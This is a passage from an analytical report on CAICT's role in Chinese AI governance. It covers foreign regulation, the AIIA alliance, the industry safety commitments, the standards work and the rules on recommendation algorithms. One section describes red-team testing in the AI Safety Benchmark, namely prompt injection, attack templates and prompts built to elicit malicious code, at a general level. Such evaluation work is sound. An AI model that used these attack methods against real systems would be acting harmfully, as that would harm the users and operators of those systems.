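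The plan uses the word "governance" but has little to do with safety. In its 2024 paper, CAICT warned that a flaw in an open model can spread quickly to many countries, and that national regulators struggle to enforce rules on such models. A shared platform would be a good place to report and fix these flaws, but the 2025 proposals concentrate on sharing resources.

CAICT called for rules on data flows seven years earlier. It now also wants countries that trust one another, such as the BRICS members or China and its Southeast Asian neighbours, to agree on common standards and lists of approved companies for moving data across borders.

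### How CAICT reads European and American rules

CAICT's account of foreign regulation changed almost as much as its recommendations. In 2022, CAICT said the EU was moving steadily from ethics to law and hoped to lead the world in setting AI rules. It called the draft AI Act the world's first systematic law on AI and praised its supporting measures as fairly complete. In the 2025 report, CAICT stressed the EU's efforts to leave companies room to innovate. It noted that the Act takes effect in stages, that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and that small businesses received a guide to reduce their costs.

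In 2022, CAICT described the US approach as cautious and putting innovation first, but it also listed several measures on algorithms and biometric data, which made American regulation look firmer than it was. In its 2025 report, CAICT calls a May 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent the first federal act to regulate AI, which implies that the earlier measures had not become law.

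In its 2024 paper, CAICT described American policy with an emphasis on national security, safety testing and the voluntary promises that 16 companies had made to the White House. Just over a year later, it summed up that policy as "deregulation" in pursuit of global leadership, citing President Trump's order of January 2025 to revise or repeal rules that hold back AI. CAICT presented the law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images as an exception for a specific harm.

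Most of this change reflects real events, especially the change of president in Washington, but the selection also suits CAICT's advice at home. In 2022, when CAICT was proposing its own system of grades, it emphasised a worldwide move towards binding law and classification. The 2025 report places the European and American measures under a heading about protecting the environment for innovation, and describes China as balancing development with safety. The EU's AI Act was still binding law, so a reader who relied only on the 2025 report could easily underestimate how much Europe demands of companies.

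## From recommendation to tests, standards and company commitments

CAICT's advice reaches companies through an industry alliance that it leads, a safety test that it helped build and a standards committee under its parent ministry. Its effect on Chinese law is harder to trace. CAICT helped the internet regulator prepare for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but it proposed its scheme for grading AI systems after the government had called for grading.

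### An alliance that certifies products

The alliance, AIIA, co-published the 2018 edition. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), several ministries prompted its creation in 2017, and CAICT leads it in practice. Its members include private and state-owned companies, universities and government bodies.

In the 2022 edition, CAICT describes AIIA's early work on trustworthy AI. The alliance published a self-discipline convention for the AI industry in 2019 and a set of operating guidelines in 2020. It then released its first evaluations of commercial AI, covering 16 systems from 11 companies. CAICT calls the results an important reference for buyers but does not name the systems, describe the tests or say whether any system failed. Without these details, the evaluations show that companies were willing to take part but give little indication of how trustworthy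 their products were.

Companies had commercial reasons to take part. Sheehan reports that AIIA and CAICT evaluate and certify many kinds of product, from deep learning software to face-recognition turnstiles. A certificate gives a company an idea of where regulation is heading and something to show government buyers, though it does not fully protect the company from legal trouble. Companies therefore have a reason to follow CAICT's advice even where no law requires it.

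### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT and AIIA test large models with the AI Safety Benchmark, which they built with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities. According to CAICT's 2025 report, the benchmark contains over a million test items in three areas: red lines, social ethics and data security. Testers also try to trick the models, for example with prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads). CAICT counts more than 80 attack templates in the 2025 report and more than 20 attack methods in its specialist safety report of the same month. Both figures could be right, since one method can have several templates.

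CAICT gives more detail about its test for models that write code. The testers build risky samples from fragments of real open-source projects, then use prompt attacks to generate malicious instructions. The resulting set has over 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 methods of attack.

Much less is public about the results. Neither of CAICT's January 2026 reports gives a Safety Benchmark score for any named model. The specialist report has one related finding, that CAICT measured false output at over 10 percent for language models and over 30 percent for models that also handle images or sound. It does not name the models or describe the questions, and harder questions would produce higher rates. CAICT may have good reason to keep test items private, because developers could train their models on them, but it could still publish scores.

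The term "red lines" can also mislead. In international discussions of AI safety, a red line is often a dangerous ability or behaviour that developers must not allow. CAICT links the benchmark's red lines to compliance, and Chinese compliance includes political censorship. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Sheehan says the regulator's mandatory tests have mostly concerned "content security", meaning the political risks of what models write. A model could therefore earn a good safety score partly by refusing to discuss politics. This is an inference about CAICT's benchmark, because CAICT does not say in either report how many of the million items are political.

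The best defence of the content tests is that they also cover harms most countries want to prevent, and that testing is becoming broader. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five areas: content, protection, applications, settings and frontier risks. Sheehan sees a similar change at the regulator, which over about two years has begun to deal with psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. Separate scores for each area would let outsiders judge how far the change has gone.

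### Promises from 22 companies

In December 2024, AIIA published a set of promises that CAICT had drafted for companies to sign. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Signatories promise to:

- appoint a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, and manage risks throughout development and use;
- test models before releasing or updating them, including with experts who simulate attacks;
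- protect training data from tampering and users' data from unauthorised access;
- monitor the hardware and software that run their models, and prepare for security incidents;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
- study the risks of newer uses, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was not among them. CAICT put the total at 22 in January 2026 but did not name the five new signatories. No later count has been confirmed.

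In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing to meet their six commitments. According to CAICT, they described 43 practices, including the structure of their safety teams, their methods for simulated attacks and their emergency plans. That averages about 2.4 practices per company, so the disclosures are better read as selected examples than as full accounts. There is also no sign that an outsider checked them. CAICT suggests that the industry could use sandboxes and third parties to verify disclosures in future, which implies that such checks were not yet routine.

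The Chinese text resembles the promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording and thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models.

The Chinese commitments lack the strongest promise made in Seoul. Companies there agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The Chinese signatories promise to set "realistic" baselines for risk and to have a process for reducing it, but they have not promised to withhold a model if testing finds a dangerous ability. Singer suggests that red lines may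 have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy and was trying not to look heavy-handed.

The text also sets no penalty for breaking a promise and says only that signatories accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". The Seoul commitments are voluntary too, and Singer argues that the Chinese promises carry extra weight because MIIT backs CAICT and AIIA. Chinese companies have reason to think that a promise the ministry supports today may become a rule later. This argument is fair, but it depends on the government acting, and according to CAICT, companies still choose what to disclose.

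CAICT also led work on the *China AI Safety Commitments Framework*, which it released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. CAICT says the framework strengthens agreement on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. It gives no more detail in either January 2026 report, so it is unclear whether the framework includes a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

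### Standards under MIIT

Standards can make the same ideas more precise. In July 2025, a working group of MIIT's AI standards committee published a guide to the safety standards it wants for industry and information technology. CAICT lists seven areas in the guide: governance capability, basic safety, network security, data security, algorithm and model safety, application safety, and "enabling safety", a term CAICT does not explain.

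CAICT's table of 20 key standards for 2025 includes two on safety governance, and both closely match its own work. One would set a method for testing the safety of large models, as the AI Safety Benchmark does. It was still awaiting approval as a project when the 2025 report came out. The other would specify how an organisation manages the risks of an AI system, including through its staff, procedures and controls. CAICT is leading that standard, which covers much of the same ground as the company procedure in its December 2024 paper on risk governance.

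This is the clearest case of CAICT's advice becoming more formal, although the two projects were unfinished in January 2026. A published standard would give customers and auditors a fixed text to check a company against. It is not yet clear whether the standard would also set a limit on acceptable risk.

The committee works on far more than safety. In 2025 it helped publish 20 standards and collected 176 proposals for new ones, on subjects including computing clusters, data sets and humanoid robots. These totals are therefore a poor measure of its attention to risk.

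### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

The best evidence that CAICT influenced binding rules comes from 2019. Early that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, asked AIIA to form a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sheehan reconstructed the committee's work from slides on AIIA's website.

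The committee drafted a pledge for companies that use algorithms to recommend news and other content. Signatories would promise to protect users' data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". The committee also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 AIIA had turned them into a certificate for news recommendation systems. The committee asked companies to describe software that creates or detects deepfakes, and began to design tests for the detectors.

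| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2019 | CAC asks AIIA to form the committee |
| November and December 2019 | CAC issues its first rules on deepfakes and on personalised content |
| 2020 | AIIA offers its certificate for news recommendation systems |
| August 2021 | CAC publishes draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
| March 2022 | The rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| January 2023 | Rules on deepfakes and other generated content take effect |

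The rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies to let users switch recommendations off and to spread "positive energy", which echoes the pledge. But the dates do not show that CAICT thought of these ideas first, because CAC had asked for the work and issued its own early rules during the committee's first year.

Other parts of the rules clearly came from elsewhere. Sheehan traces the original concern to the Communist Party's anger at Toutiao, a popular news app whose founder said in 2016 that it did not need an editor-in-chief. Protections for delivery workers followed a 2020 magazine article about the algorithms that set their routes and deadlines. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes".

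Sheehan concludes that the committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. Singer goes further and writes that recommendations from AIIA's working groups "formed the foundation" of both regulations. Sheehan's much more detailed account supports the more modest claim. It also concerns CAICT's committee work, and does not show that officials took a rule from the 2018 edition or any other white paper.

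### Grading by risk

CAICT followed policy on grading. The 2022 edition cites Chinese guidelines on algorithms from 2021, and the nine cells were CAICT's suggestion for how to do the grading.

The general idea has since spread. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for tests based on risk level and for classified, graded management. MIIT's standards committee is also planning a standard for classifying and grading large models. CAICT lists that project under model evaluation, so the standard may grade models by capability rather than risk.

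The closest match to the grid is a scheme for finance. CAICT calls it "two-dimensional" because one scale has four levels of autonomy and the other rates the risk of each use by its effect on customers' money, the institution's own money and the market. It is more practical than the nine cells because it covers named uses such as investment, credit decisions, customer service and marketing copy. But CAICT's AI institute wrote the finance report with a committee of China's internet finance association, so the scheme is evidence that CAICT has developed the idea further, not that a regulator has adopted it.

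Neither binding Chinese rules nor the recent frameworks from TC260, which works under CAC, are known to use the nine cells or credit CAICT with them. Sheehan describes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in 2025, as a broad list of risks that now serves as a plan for new technical standards, but does not say that it draws on CAICT's work. In May 2026, TC260 released *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes it as a principles-based reference document for developers, providers and users of AI applications.

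China has continued to make binding rules through other channels. It regulates generative AI services and requires labels on AI-generated content. Regulators also published draft rules on human-like AI companions. CAICT noted the draft in January 2026 and warned that users can become emotionally dependent on AI. The rules took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. CAICT was reporting on a policy already under way, so the timing doesn't show that the idea came from CAICT.

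The same bulletin shows that the regulator has much more power than CAICT. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products, while CAICT's best-known commitments have 22 signatories. The bulletin also reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, wants to speed up work on a national AI law. Such a law could determine which systems face stricter duties, and would test CAICT's influence better than anything so far.

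### How outsiders judge CAICT's influence

Researchers abroad agree that CAICT matters, but place it below the bodies that make decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) listed it among the think tanks and scholars that contribute to China's AI rules, and identified CAC as the clear leader in writing them. Three years later, Sheehan labeled MIIT "Tech Support". MIIT co-signs CAC's regulations, and CAICT and other bodies under the ministry do much of the technical work that informs them.

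CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China formed from existing institutions as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest called the association's emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of frontier AI. In 2026, Sheehan thought that members such as CAICT play significant roles in testing and policy, but could not tell whether the association has any power beyond theirs.

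### Adviser, tester and ministry institute

One objection to CAICT is that it is too close to MIIT, its own ministry, to criticise it. Neither Sheehan nor Singer says this. It is an inference from CAICT's position, but it fits the reports, in which CAICT readily criticises the technology and foreign rules but seldom Chinese policy. The best reply is that an institute outside the government might speak more freely but have less effect. CAC turned to AIIA in 2019 because it needed technical knowledge and contact with companies, and CAICT could supply both. This explains why officials listen to CAICT, but does not show that CAICT is a good judge of whether Chinese policy works.

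CAICT has an interest in the tests it recommends, because it also offers them, and in the standards it helps to write. There is no evidence that it has distorted a result or a standard to win business, so any bias is again an inference. Someone has to build the first tests, and people who have tested real models are likely to write better standards. CAICT also shares the work with more than 30 partners, although some of these are companies that may make the models being tested.

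CAICT could answer much of this objection by publishing the scores of named models, with enough of its method for another laboratory to repeat the tests and check the results. CAICT itself points to a pilot scheme in Singapore, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and the organisers published a report on common problems and good practice.
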